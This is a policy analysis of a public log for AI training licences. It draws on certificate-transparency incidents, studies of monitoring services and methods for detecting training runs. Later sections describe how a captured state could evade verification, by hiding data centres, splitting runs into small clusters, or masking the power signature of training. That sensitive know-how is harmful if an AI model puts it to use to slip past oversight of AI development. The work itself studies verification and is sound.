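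Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) suggests that Fina issued the certificates by mistake. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The other names on the certificates support this. Most were unregistered domains such as test1.hr, and at least one certificate was for a made-up company called TEST D.D. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it couldn't rule that out or verify Fina's statement that the private keys had never left its control.

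Fina put the certificates in public logs. It revoked several within minutes, but one stayed valid from 24 May until 4 September 2025. The first public notice that Cloudflare lists is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, over 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its scheme for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both.

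On 3 September Zhang (2025) described the certificates in *Incident Report*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list, and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare's team saw a mailing-list report that morning and replied 34 minutes later. By the evening Microsoft, whose Windows software trusted Fina, had begun to block the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them early the next day, less than 20 hours after Cloudflare's team saw the report.

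Cloudflare missed the twelve certificates even though it runs logs itself and offers its customers a service that warns them about this kind of certificate. It gave three reasons. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had so many names and certificates, and so little filtering, that its staff couldn't keep up with the alerts. It also hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains, because there were so many false alarms.

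This case is a strong example of Gutmann's point. Palmer expected likely targets to watch for their own names, but this target failed to do so despite being well placed to. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, estimates that the Fina unit responsible for the certificates in Zhang's report had only about 201 unexpired certificates, few enough for someone to read the whole list in an afternoon. A log of training licences could also go unread, even if it were short.

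Within about a day, readers of Zhang's report had pointed out more bad certificates from Fina, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle, several for private network addresses, and others for names with spaces in them. One reader said it would take a while to list all of Fina's mistakes.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky because Fina didn't have to log the certificates to make them work. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software never trusted Fina by default, and most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't check whether a certificate is logged. If Fina hadn't logged the twelve certificates, any of those programs that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. Ristić (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, points out that the industry's main rules for issuing certificates still don't require logging. Browser makers do require it, but this protects people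 only when they use software that enforces the requirement. In a licensing system, a single large data centre that didn't check the log would leave a similar gap.

### What the monitoring services miss

Few website owners read the logs themselves. They rely on monitoring services, which download the entries and let people search them by name. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) estimated that even the smallest adequate set of logs was growing by about 5 million entries, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

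In October 2018, researchers tested five services that search public certificate logs by asking each one for the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. No complete list existed, so they pooled the results from all five and compared each service with the pool. The best service, Censys, missed 12.6% of the certificates, and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. The services did much better with ordinary websites, which have fewer certificates. Censys missed 1% or less in each of the five groups of websites outside the top 1,000.

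Ayer, whose company SSLMate ran one of the five services, disputes these results. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023), he wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page responses, counted certificates that no browser would accept, and treated a precertificate as missing when SSLMate had returned the matching final certificate. He said they never showed him a valid, logged certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific, and SSLMate's reported score of 47.1% missing shouldn't be taken at face value.

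A later experiment gives him some support. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, queried six services about almost 4,000 domains for 52 days in early 2020. They separated certificates that a service sometimes failed to return from those it never returned. As shares of the 964,050 certificates in the trial, the results were:

| Service | Missing at least some of the time | Never returned |
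|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Sun and colleagues found no bugs in SSLMate. Its gaps came from delays and from searches that ended in an error message, so users would have known that something had gone wrong. Other services missed certificates without warning users. Facebook's service lost certificates between one page of results and the next. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate from an ordinary search by writing the name as "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm".

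Some search services were also slow to show new certificates. SSLMate and Google returned almost all of them within 2 days, but Censys took up to 15 days and Entrust sometimes took 51. With a 14-day waiting period for training licences, someone relying on a service as slow as Censys was then might not learn of a licence until after the training run had begun.

These figures are old, and Google has since suspended its service. Some monitors work well, but users of a search service cannot easily tell whether its answers are complete. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* describes tests that would let a website's owner hold a hired monitor responsible for failing to raise an alarm, and suggests having several monitors check one another.

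A licence log would avoid most of this trouble, because its readers could read every entry without a search service. The web's logs are now so large that SSLMate's copy fills a 51-terabyte database, as Ayer notes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. But when somebody reported one faulty certificate from the authority Certum, Ayer could use that database to search for similar mistakes by every other authority at once.

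### France, India and China

A government-controlled certificate authority is the closest match to a captured licensing office. Three such authorities were involved in incidents between 2013 and 2015, and every incident included false certificates for Google's domains.

In December 2013 Google announced that an authority operating under ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, had issued certificates for several Google sites. ANSSI blamed human error and said a government department had used the certificates to inspect encrypted traffic on its own network, with the users' knowledge. Unmitigated Risk notes that browsers blocked the certificates. Chrome later restricted ANSSI to French domains.

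In July 2014 Google found false certificates from India's National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the government's computing. The Indian regulator said that someone had compromised the Centre's issuing process. It counted four false certificates, but Google already knew of others. Chrome then limited the Indian authorities to issuing certificates for certain Indian domains.

The Chinese case, in March 2015, involved CNNIC, the state body that manages China's internet domains. CNNIC had given a customer, an Egyptian company called MCS Holdings, the power to issue certificates. MCS installed the signing key in a device for inspecting web traffic, and the device produced certificates for Google's sites. Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, and Google expected CNNIC to log all its certificates before applying to be trusted again.

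Logs probably exposed none of these cases. Google did not credit them in its announcements, and Chrome did not require authorities to log ordinary certificates until 2018. The operator of a device that creates certificates while people browse has no reason to log them. Chrome's pinning of Google's sites, which had also exposed DigiNotar, most likely exposed these cases too. If so, Gutmann was right about how well pinning protected Google, and false certificates for a small bank could have gone unnoticed.

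The incidents are also poor examples of capture. According to the official accounts, the French incident was a mistake, the Indian one was a break-in and the Chinese one was a failure to supervise a customer. Those accounts came from the authorities or their regulators, who had an interest in playing down the incidents, but nobody has shown that any of the three governments ordered the false certificates. WoSign cheated deliberately, but it was a company trying to help its customers get around a deadline.

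Since 2018, a government that wanted Chrome to accept a new false certificate has generally needed a log's promise to record it. None of these cases shows a log exposing a government that tried. The logs may have deterred governments from trying, as Unmitigated Risk suggests they may deter attackers in general, or governments may have found easier ways to spy.

The web's experience is good evidence that a licence log would expose careless issuers, as long as cloud operators refuse unlogged licences and somebody reads the entries. It is much weaker evidence that a log would expose captured issuers. Symantec and Fina left obvious test names in their certificates because they weren't trying to hide anything. A captured issuer would know that its rivals would read the licence, and could make the entry look ordinary.

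## Which improper licences would observers recognise, and which would they miss?

A false web certificate has an obvious victim, who can recognise it from the log entry alone. Google, for example, knew that it had not requested Symantec's google.com certificate. An improper training licence, however, usually names a company that wanted it. The people who might suffer if the training run produced a dangerous model are not named in the entry, and most of them will never have heard of the log.

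Readers of a licence log have to judge whether somebody else's licence followed the rules, not just search for their own names, and they often can't see the documents behind it. They would probably recognise most forged licences and many carelessly issued ones. A captured issuer could fool them for years, or avoid the log by using a data centre that its own government controls.

### Who would look instead of the victim

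Four groups have some reason to read the entries:

| Reader | Motive | Skill | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other states | Fear that a rival will gain an advantage or cause an accident | Intelligence agencies, and power over their own cloud operators | Quick to accuse rivals, slow to accuse allies |
| An international agency | Its members pay it to look | Inspectors and confidential files, if the agreement provides them | Reluctant to offend the members that fund it |
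| Rival developers | Dislike of competitors who escape costs that they have to pay | Knowledge of what a frontier run needs | May attack proper licences too, and ignore favours they hope to receive |
| Civil society | Public safety, and a reputation for finding things | Satellite images, company records and patience | Sees most in open countries and at well-publicised sites |

Other states would probably make the most important discoveries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They expect countries to trust an outside agency's good faith more readily than a rival's, but such an agency would take longer to set up and would have no spies.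 A country with weak intelligence services could instead rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

That works only while the two rivals want different things. If both wanted larger training runs than the rules allow, each might overlook the other's improper licences. A government may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the spy who reported it. A public log would help in the second case, because the government could cite the log entry without mentioning the spy.

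Civil-society groups can be good at this sort of work. C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched six and a half months of Chinese procurement contracts. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, often within large orders for many other products. A group that can do this could also read a few hundred licences a year, but only if somebody makes them available.

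The log may go unread even though four groups could read it. Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates for its own IP address despite selling a monitoring service, and a licence has no equivalent owner responsible for checking it. The agreement should assign at least two bodies from rival countries to read every entry during the 14-day waiting period and publish a note confirming that they have.

### Forged licences

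Country A's issuer can recognise a forged licence because it knows which licences it granted. Suppose an intruder steals its key and signs licence 41 for Company X. The operator in Country B requires outside signatures, and the intruder has to show the entry to the mirrors to get them. The issuer can then see that the mirrors' copies contain 41 entries while its own register lists only 40.

The thief could instead stop the issuer from seeing the mirrors' copies, perhaps by tampering with its internet connection. But the issuer has to submit a new tree head every day. When it next submits one for 40 entries, the witnesses will refuse to sign it because they have already signed one for 41. The issuer would learn of the theft within about a day, well before the run could begin.

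Recognising licences issued by an intruder depends on the issuer keeping an accurate register somewhere the intruder can't reach, which DigiNotar failed to do. The register should be on a separate computer, and someone outside the licensing office should compare it with the log each morning.

A respectable developer can also recognise a forgery if the thief uses its name to rent chips. The entry would contain the thief's public key, and the developer would know that it had never applied. This is the one case in which a licence works like a web certificate, since the developer only has to search for its own name. If the developer had paid the thief, it would not report the entry, and detection would depend on the issuer.

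### Careless licences

A careless issuer thinks that the licence is proper, so it doesn't disguise its mistakes. Readers can find many of them by comparing the entry with the rules, and a short program can do most of the work. Certificate authorities use similar programs, known as linters, to check web certificates. A licence monitor might start with these rules:

| Subject | What would raise an alarm |
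|---|---|
| Authority | The maximum computing is above the issuer's cap |
| Safety case | The hash is missing, or is the same as on a licence for a different run |
| Notice | The permitted dates begin less than 14 days after the mirrors signed |
| Legal basis | The licence relies on an exemption that doesn't cover runs of this size |
| Site | The data centre is too small to finish the run within the permitted dates |
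| Overlap | Two licences use the same chips at the same time |
| Splitting | One developer holds several licences just below the cap |

Suppose the agreement lets a national issuer approve runs of up to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on its own and requires a second country's consent above that. If Country A's staff approve a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without that consent, anyone who reads the entry can see the mistake. The witnesses would still sign the tree head, but Country B's regulator could tell its operators to refuse the licence.

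Rules like these work only on fields that a monitor can see, so an issuer that hides a field disables the rules that use it. The rules also can't show how carefully anyone read the safety case, because its hash doesn't depend on that.

### Three hundred licences and fifteen flags

Suppose that all the issuers together grant 300 licences in a year and that six are improper, four through carelessness and two through capture. The monitors' rules flag 5% of the total, or 15 licences. The results might look like this:

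| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Captured | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Proper | 12 | 282 | 294 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

These numbers are invented, but the zero is realistic. Captured officials know the rules and can fill in the form correctly.

Four out of five flags are false alarms. That rate would overwhelm anyone monitoring web certificates, but it hardly matters for licences, which produce little more than one flag a month. One reviewer could spend two weeks on each flag and still have five months of the year left.

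The licences without flags are the main difficulty. Before the monitors apply any rules, 2 in 300 licences (0.67%) come from captured issuers. Among the 285 that pass, the share rises slightly to 0.70%, because the rules removed 15 honest licences and no captured ones. A government that cites a clean record in the log to defend its issuer is therefore offering no evidence against capture. Stricter rules might not help, because a captured issuer could read them and adapt.

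It can't adapt to a random choice made after it has logged the licence. Suppose reviewers pick 15 of the 285 unflagged licences and examine the full safety cases. The chance that they pick at least one of the two captured licences is:

1 − (270/285 × 269/284) ≈ 10%

Observers would have to examine 84 safety cases to have an even chance of finding a false one. Sampling makes little sense with so few licences, and an international agency should read every safety case in confidence. At a week each, 300 safety cases would occupy about seven full-time reviewers for a year. By comparison, renting the chips for Company X's run would cost $144 million. The figure of 84 assumes that a reviewer who opens a false safety case will recognise it, which may be optimistic.

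### A false safety case with a correct hash

Suppose Company X's safety case falsely claims that the company has removed material about dangerous viruses from the training data and that an outside team will test the model every fortnight. Country A's captured issuer knows that both claims are false, but it hashes the document, logs the licence and waits 14 days. Every field in the entry is in order. A reader can learn from it that the licence exists, who granted it and when, but not that the safety case is false.

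If a reviewer later obtains the document, they can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. If the two match, the document is the exact text behind the licence, not a better version that Company X substituted after people started asking questions. The reviewer can then look for claims that should have left evidence.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline how inspectors might test such claims. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly match, as they should if Company X trained on the data it described. They could also repeat the experiments behind a safety case, or consult a record of them that the developer can't secretly edit. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not be secure enough for this against a hostile state,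 in which case inspectors would have to read the developer's code.

An employee might expose the false document sooner. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially see some of their employer's claims and meet inspectors regularly in person. A Company X engineer who read the logged safety case would know that no outside team had ever visited. The hash would then prevent the company from claiming that the engineer had seen an early draft.

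The hash has three weaknesses that the licensing rules would have to address. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, so a company could claim to have lost the file. An issuer could also log the hash of a blank page. Both tricks fail if the company has to deposit a copy with the international agency before the 14 days begin, and the agency checks that it matches the log. Third, a safety case could be too vague to be false, for example if it contained only a promise of "appropriate testing". A standard form with fields for datasets, tests and dates would give inspectors something to check.

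Even with these measures, most of the evidence would appear during or after the training run. An inspection in month three could prove that Country A's officials lied in month one, but the model might already exist by then. Captured officials may still hesitate to sign their names to a document that inspectors can test for years.

### Data centres that do not check

So far the captured issuer has had to log the licence because the operator insists on it, but some operators won't. A lazy operator may skip the checks to keep a valuable customer. Its regulator can discover this fairly easily by placing test orders with faulty licence files. Any operator that accepts a file without the outside signatures should pay a large fine.

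Regulators could run such tests only on their own territory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend undercover operations against illegal trade in AI chips, but warn that running them across borders would raise serious concerns about sovereignty. A captured government would therefore be the only one testing its operators, and it would report that they had all passed.

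That government may not need an improper licence. Suppose Country A moves Company X's run from Country B to a data centre at home and orders the operator to begin. Country A's log still has 40 entries, all proper, and every inclusion and consistency proof is valid. This is the most serious objection to a licence log, and no improvement to the log can answer it. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so a system for detecting violations is only about as good as its weakest part. Even a perfect log would therefore add very little against a state that can hide a large data centre.

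Few states are in that position. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many countries have data centres on their soil that they don't fully control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 sites outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre locally doesn't guarantee a country's independence if foreigners run it. A captured government in such a country would have to persuade a foreign company to ignore the log, and that company would also have to consider how its own government might respond.

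The United States and China could both find willing operators at home, so the log would constrain small and medium-sized countries much more than the two that matter most. The smaller countries would be right to complain.

### Comparing the log with what observers see

The only way to discover an unlogged run is to look for the run itself. Observers who keep a separate list of large training runs can compare it with the log, which gives four possible results:

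| | Observers see a run | Observers see no run |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence in the log** | They check the site, dates and size against the entry | The run hasn't happened, or they missed it |
| **No licence in the log** | They may have found an unlicensed run | Nothing happened, or somebody hid a run successfully |

A logged run that observers fail to see is more useful than it looks, because it shows how much they miss. Suppose they compile their list without consulting the log, and it includes 200 of the 300 licensed runs. They have found two-thirds. If the list also includes four unlicensed runs, a simple estimate of the true number is:

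4 ÷ (2/3) = 6

So observers probably missed about two unlicensed runs. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The true number of unlicensed runs is probably higher than six, because a state will hide an illegal run much more carefully than a company hides a legal one. If observers find no unlicensed runs, the formula gives zero, but that is not good evidence that there are none.

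A busy data centre with no logged licence doesn't prove a violation, because the chips may be running an existing model for users or doing a training run too small to need a licence. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for an explanation, through investigations, to a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. They would also consider whether the host government had reported the run itself. It should know before foreigners do, so its silence would suggest it was involved.

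### How well could outsiders see a run?

Researchers usually measure data centres in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lasting 60 days would then need:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 48,000 H100s

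A site of that size would draw about 48 megawatts, and outsiders would have a good chance of finding it if nobody were trying to hide it. Epoch AI's public database began with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of that computing, according to *AI data centers*. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group finds sites through company announcements, news, social media, other databases and its own earlier research, which works best when the owners like publicity.

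Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In its image from August 2026, coloured blurs on some of the cooling fans suggest that they were turning. At 40% of full speed, the site could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 36 days. An observer can't tell from the fans whether the site is training a model or serving one, and so could say only that it is large enough to need watching. China's total computing power is even less certain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats it as an unanswered question.

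Deliberate hiding makes the evidence much weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that observers can find most data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them. These sites need large cooling systems that look odd on a small building, whereas a site a tenth as big can use the same kind as a hospital or hotel. The threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. If a state is trying to hide its sites, they say nobody can rule out secret ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 48,000 chips in the example fall in the middle of that range.

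A state could also divide the run among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work meant it needed 30% more computation, 13 such clusters would be enough for the 60-day run. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so new ones are relatively easy to track.

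The chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. Epoch AI finds that the chips publicly alleged to be diverted or missing by the end of 2025 were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, and is almost certain that the amount smuggled into China is higher. Some of the allegations may be false, but 300,000 H100s would be enough for six secret runs of the size in the example.

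Lower licensing thresholds would make improper licences harder for observers to recognise. Scher and colleagues want to ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. By their figures, 1,000 H100s at full speed could reach the higher limit in 12 days. They rate satellite images as only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips and don't count on them at all for one of 100. They still believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but it would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. A licence log that relied on outside observers instead would need a much higher threshold.

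An electricity meter inside a known data centre may be able to distinguish training from other work. Training alternates between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so its power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

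Only one of the eight methods tested for hiding the rhythm worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle wildly. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. On those figures, Company X would need about 1.9 to 3.7 times as many chips to conceal its run without making it longer.

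These results are promising, but the power readings were simulated, and other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm. The method also requires someone to install a meter, which Country A would never allow at a secret site. For declared sites, a licensing agreement should require meters outside the operator's control and a comparison of their readings with the log. Anyone could then see whether a run had started without a licence, or had continued into May on a licence that expired in April.

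For secret sites, observers would depend mostly on information from people. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as useful extras that a determined state can get around. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which governments could use now, but say it is unclear how effective any of the three are. The more technical methods, including power sensors and security features in the chips, will probably be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a somewhat more hopeful assessment, in which verifying rules on data-centre AI is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

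A training run is harder to keep secret when more people work on it. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Any one of them could have told an inspector if the training had been unlicensed. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a captured government will need fewer engineers, so fewer people will be able to report an unlicensed run.

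## What would a public licence log give away?

Company X's competitors, foreign intelligence services and anyone who wanted to damage a data centre could download the same log entries as monitors, at least 14 days before a training run began. The site and the dates would help them most. Outsiders can already find or estimate much of the rest, and an entry contains none of the code, data or methods that make one company's models better than another's.

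### What each field reveals

| Field | What an outsider could learn | What they can see already |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the developer has moved, changed or abandoned a run | Very little |
| Issuer | Which country approved the run | Usually obvious from where the company is based |
| Developer | Who is training a frontier model | Well known for large companies, but not for a newcomer |
| Developer's key | Almost nothing, unless two companies use the same one | Nothing |
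| Data centre | Which building to watch, infiltrate or attack | The building, but rarely what is running in it |
| Maximum computing | Roughly what the run costs and how capable the model may be | A rough estimate from the size of the site |
| Permitted dates | When the model will be ready, and when an interruption would hurt most | Very little before release |
| Legal basis | Whether the run relies on, say, a military exemption | Very little |
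| Safety case | Nothing directly, but the hash can confirm that a leaked copy is real | Nothing |

The computing cap looks vague, but a rival could work backwards from it. The operator checks that Company X's chips couldn't exceed the cap even at full speed, so the cap and the dates together limit how many chips there can be:

3 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 58,000

Company X is actually renting 50,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rival would estimate the bill at $167 million, while the actual bill is $144 million. That estimate is close enough to help the rival decide how much to spend on its own next model. Belfield (2025) accepts in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies may consider the amount of computing commercially sensitive for this reason.

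Naming the site gives away less than it seems to, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Its owner has often announced it, planning records may give its address and power supply, and satellite images show its cooling equipment. It can be harder to tell whether the site is used for training, because an operator can divide it between training and other work. Observers of Huawei's data centre at Horinger could not tell from its fans which it was doing. This casts doubt on Belfield's argument that it will become increasingly obvious where frontier training runs happen, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for that purpose.

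From the public log entry, a foreign intelligence service would learn whose network to break into and whose staff to recruit. If it wanted to steal the finished model, it would know to be ready by 29 April. A saboteur would know in which weeks to cut the power. Each day of interruption would waste $2.4 million in chip rental, although Company X could resume from its last saved copy.

The legal basis could be the most sensitive field for a government. Any foreign intelligence service that read an entry citing a military exemption would learn that the armed forces were paying for a new model and which company was building it. A captured issuer would also want to hide this field more than any other, because a false exemption is an easy way to excuse a training run that breaks the rules.

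Anyone who had bought a stolen copy of the safety case could use the hash in the log to check that it was genuine, and this would help journalists as much as spies.

### What several entries reveal together

Suppose Company X has held three earlier licences, and each time it released a model about 12 weeks after the licence expired. A rival that reads the new entry on 16 February 2028 can predict that the next release will come around 22 July, even though no single entry contains a release date. The rival then has five months to bring forward its own model or cut its prices.

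Rising caps on the computing a company was licensed to use would show that its budget was growing. A withdrawal followed by a new licence for the same amount of computing would suggest that a run had failed, which investors would want to know before the company told them. If a company that normally trained a model every six months had no licence for a year, its competitors might conclude that it was short of money or chips.

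Web certificate logs have the same weakness. Each certificate renewal adds an entry, so an attacker can judge whether anyone is still maintaining the site, as APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) points out. Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Vulnerable*, tested whether this helps attackers choose targets. New websites were no more likely to have known security flaws than sites that had just renewed. But sites that were still online after their certificates had expired tended to run older software with more known flaws. An attacker can see from the log that a certificate was not renewed, and removing a field from the entries would not hide this.

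### How quickly strangers read a log

Scheitle and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, measured how soon people use what they find in public logs of website certificates. They created 11 website names from random characters, obtained certificates for them and told nobody. Anyone who looked up one of these names had almost certainly found it, directly or indirectly, through a log. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after its log entry appeared. Nine of the 11 sites had a visitor within about two hours. One machine tried 30 ports (the numbered channels a computer's services use), probably to find a way in.

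Later studies found more of this activity. In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis registered 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021 and received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 internet addresses. The first request came an average of 5.9 minutes after registration, and sometimes after only 12 seconds. They identified 105 malicious campaigns. Fewer than 2% of the addresses also belonged to bots that scan the internet without using logs, so the logs attracted a largely separate group of visitors.

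Pletinckx and colleagues compared logged websites with similar ones they had kept out of the logs. Among sites using IPv6, which has too many addresses for anyone to try them all, the logged site received 2,700 packets of data and the unlogged one received none. In the 2018 study, the IPv6 addresses had attracted no scans. The newest study, *How Did You Find That Address?* (Kappes, Steger and colleagues, 2026), advertised names through logs and two other kinds of public list, and recorded 9.4 million scanning packets in six months. That total covers all three sources, so it doesn't show that logs are getting more dangerous.

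Many of these visitors were harmless. Kondracki and colleagues found that most of the addresses visited only names that resembled well-known brands, and probably belonged to companies looking for fraudulent websites. Only 4.5% of the addresses appeared on lists of known malicious addresses. A training licence also doesn't give an attacker a new computer to connect to, so a bot that reads it can't do much within 12 seconds.

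Bots read new entries in certificate transparency logs within minutes, but Cloudflare overlooked Fina's false certificates for over 18 months. People who want to exploit a licence log will probably read it promptly, even if nobody is checking it for improper licences. An issuer also can't remove an entry that turns out to be harmful.

### Why the web refused to hide names

Companies asked for a way to keep some names out of the web's certificate logs. Under a scheme called redaction, the entry for top.secret.example.com might show only ?.?.example.com. In March 2016, Sleevi asked in *Policy Discussion* for views on whether Chrome should accept redaction. He ruled out unlimited redaction, because a certificate authority could then log a certificate for "?.com" and no website's owner could tell whether it covered their site.

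One compromise would have hidden "top" but not "secret" in top.secret.example.com. Sleevi explained that hiding both could conceal mistakes inside a large organisation, where the team that runs the mail server might obtain a certificate for the main website. Laurie suggested letting the owner of example.com decide how much to hide and ask for any certificate that hid too much to be cancelled. Others wanted nothing hidden, partly because they expected certificate authorities to misuse any exception.

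Chrome decided in May 2016 not to accept redacted certificates, though Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, left open the possibility of reconsidering if someone found a solution that met the objections. Symantec, which had to log all its certificates from June, put redacted ones in a separate log called Deneb that Chrome didn't trust. Engineers couldn't agree on a technical method either, and Messeri wrote in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* that certificate authorities and browser makers were both unhappy with the options. Stradling and Messeri last revised their draft standard in January 2017 and let it expire that July.

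The authorities tried again in November. Kirk Hall argued on behalf of Entrust, Secom, Comodo and others in a message that Zacharopoulos (2017), in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, quotes in full. Businesses didn't want to publish the layout of their internal networks. Makers of security cameras didn't want to reveal where the cameras were, and manufacturers didn't want competitors to count the devices they had shipped. A company could avoid naming each machine by using one certificate for all of them, but it might then copy the same private key to hundreds of servers, and a thief could steal the key by breaking into any one of them.

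Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration replied that redaction would make everyone less safe. He argued that it would complicate the software and that companies would hide names by default, out of misplaced caution. Some owners would also lose track of certificates for their own sites, for example after buying another company. Mill thought depending on a secret server name was dangerous. He said his agency and the Defense Department planned to log every certificate from a new public authority and had not asked for redaction.

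The Defense Department's position is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the department could keep its most secret systems off that authority. But Mill's warning about hiding names by default also applies to licences. If issuers could hide any field they chose, honest issuers would soon hide every field to please developers, and a captured issuer's entry would look like all the others. The agreement should therefore fix which fields an issuer may hide.

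### The export licence model

The United States keeps most export licences secret. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department must withhold licence applications, licences and its decisions from the public, even in response to freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary of Commerce can release them if doing so is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask to see them but generally may not disclose confidential material.

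Export licences are confidential partly for commercial reasons. An application shows who an exporter's customers are and what they are buying, and companies would be less frank if competitors could read it. The other reason is security. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) says that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinates export controls, keeps individual licences confidential to stop sensitive technology from spreading.

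Export licence disclosure would be a poor model for training licences because the Secretary who decides whether to release an export licence heads the department that granted it. If training licences worked this way, Country A's captured issuer could decide that revealing Company X's licence was against the national interest, and nobody outside the government could check.

America's Arms Export Control Act is a better precedent. It also protects much of what exporters submit, but the government may not withhold the types and quantities of weapons it has licensed, or the countries they are licensed for, unless the president decides releasing this information would harm the national interest. A government that won't publish anything about a training run should have to explain why it needs more secrecy than arms exports do.

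### The case for publishing

Some AI forecasters want to publish far more than licences. They propose a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Nearly all research, including the code and experiments, would be public as it happens, but the finished models and some of the training data would stay secret.

Their main argument for publication is that governments will otherwise regulate badly. If only a company's own staff understand its safety case, officials have to rely on advice from people with a financial interest in the answer. Outside experts could find mistakes in a published safety case. Cheating would also be harder, because a company might outwit a few overworked inspectors but couldn't predict what thousands of strangers would look for. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods if they had to share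 them immediately.

The forecasters accept that secret projects would benefit from this openness. They estimate how much algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods, would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share that would leak |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, and inspectors publish edited reports | 47% |
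| Researchers and inspectors stay inside the site and can't send information out | 14% |

They call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. Still, a licence entry would reveal far less than even the strictest of these arrangements, because it wouldn't describe training methods. It would also bring fewer of the benefits, since outsiders couldn't read the safety case.

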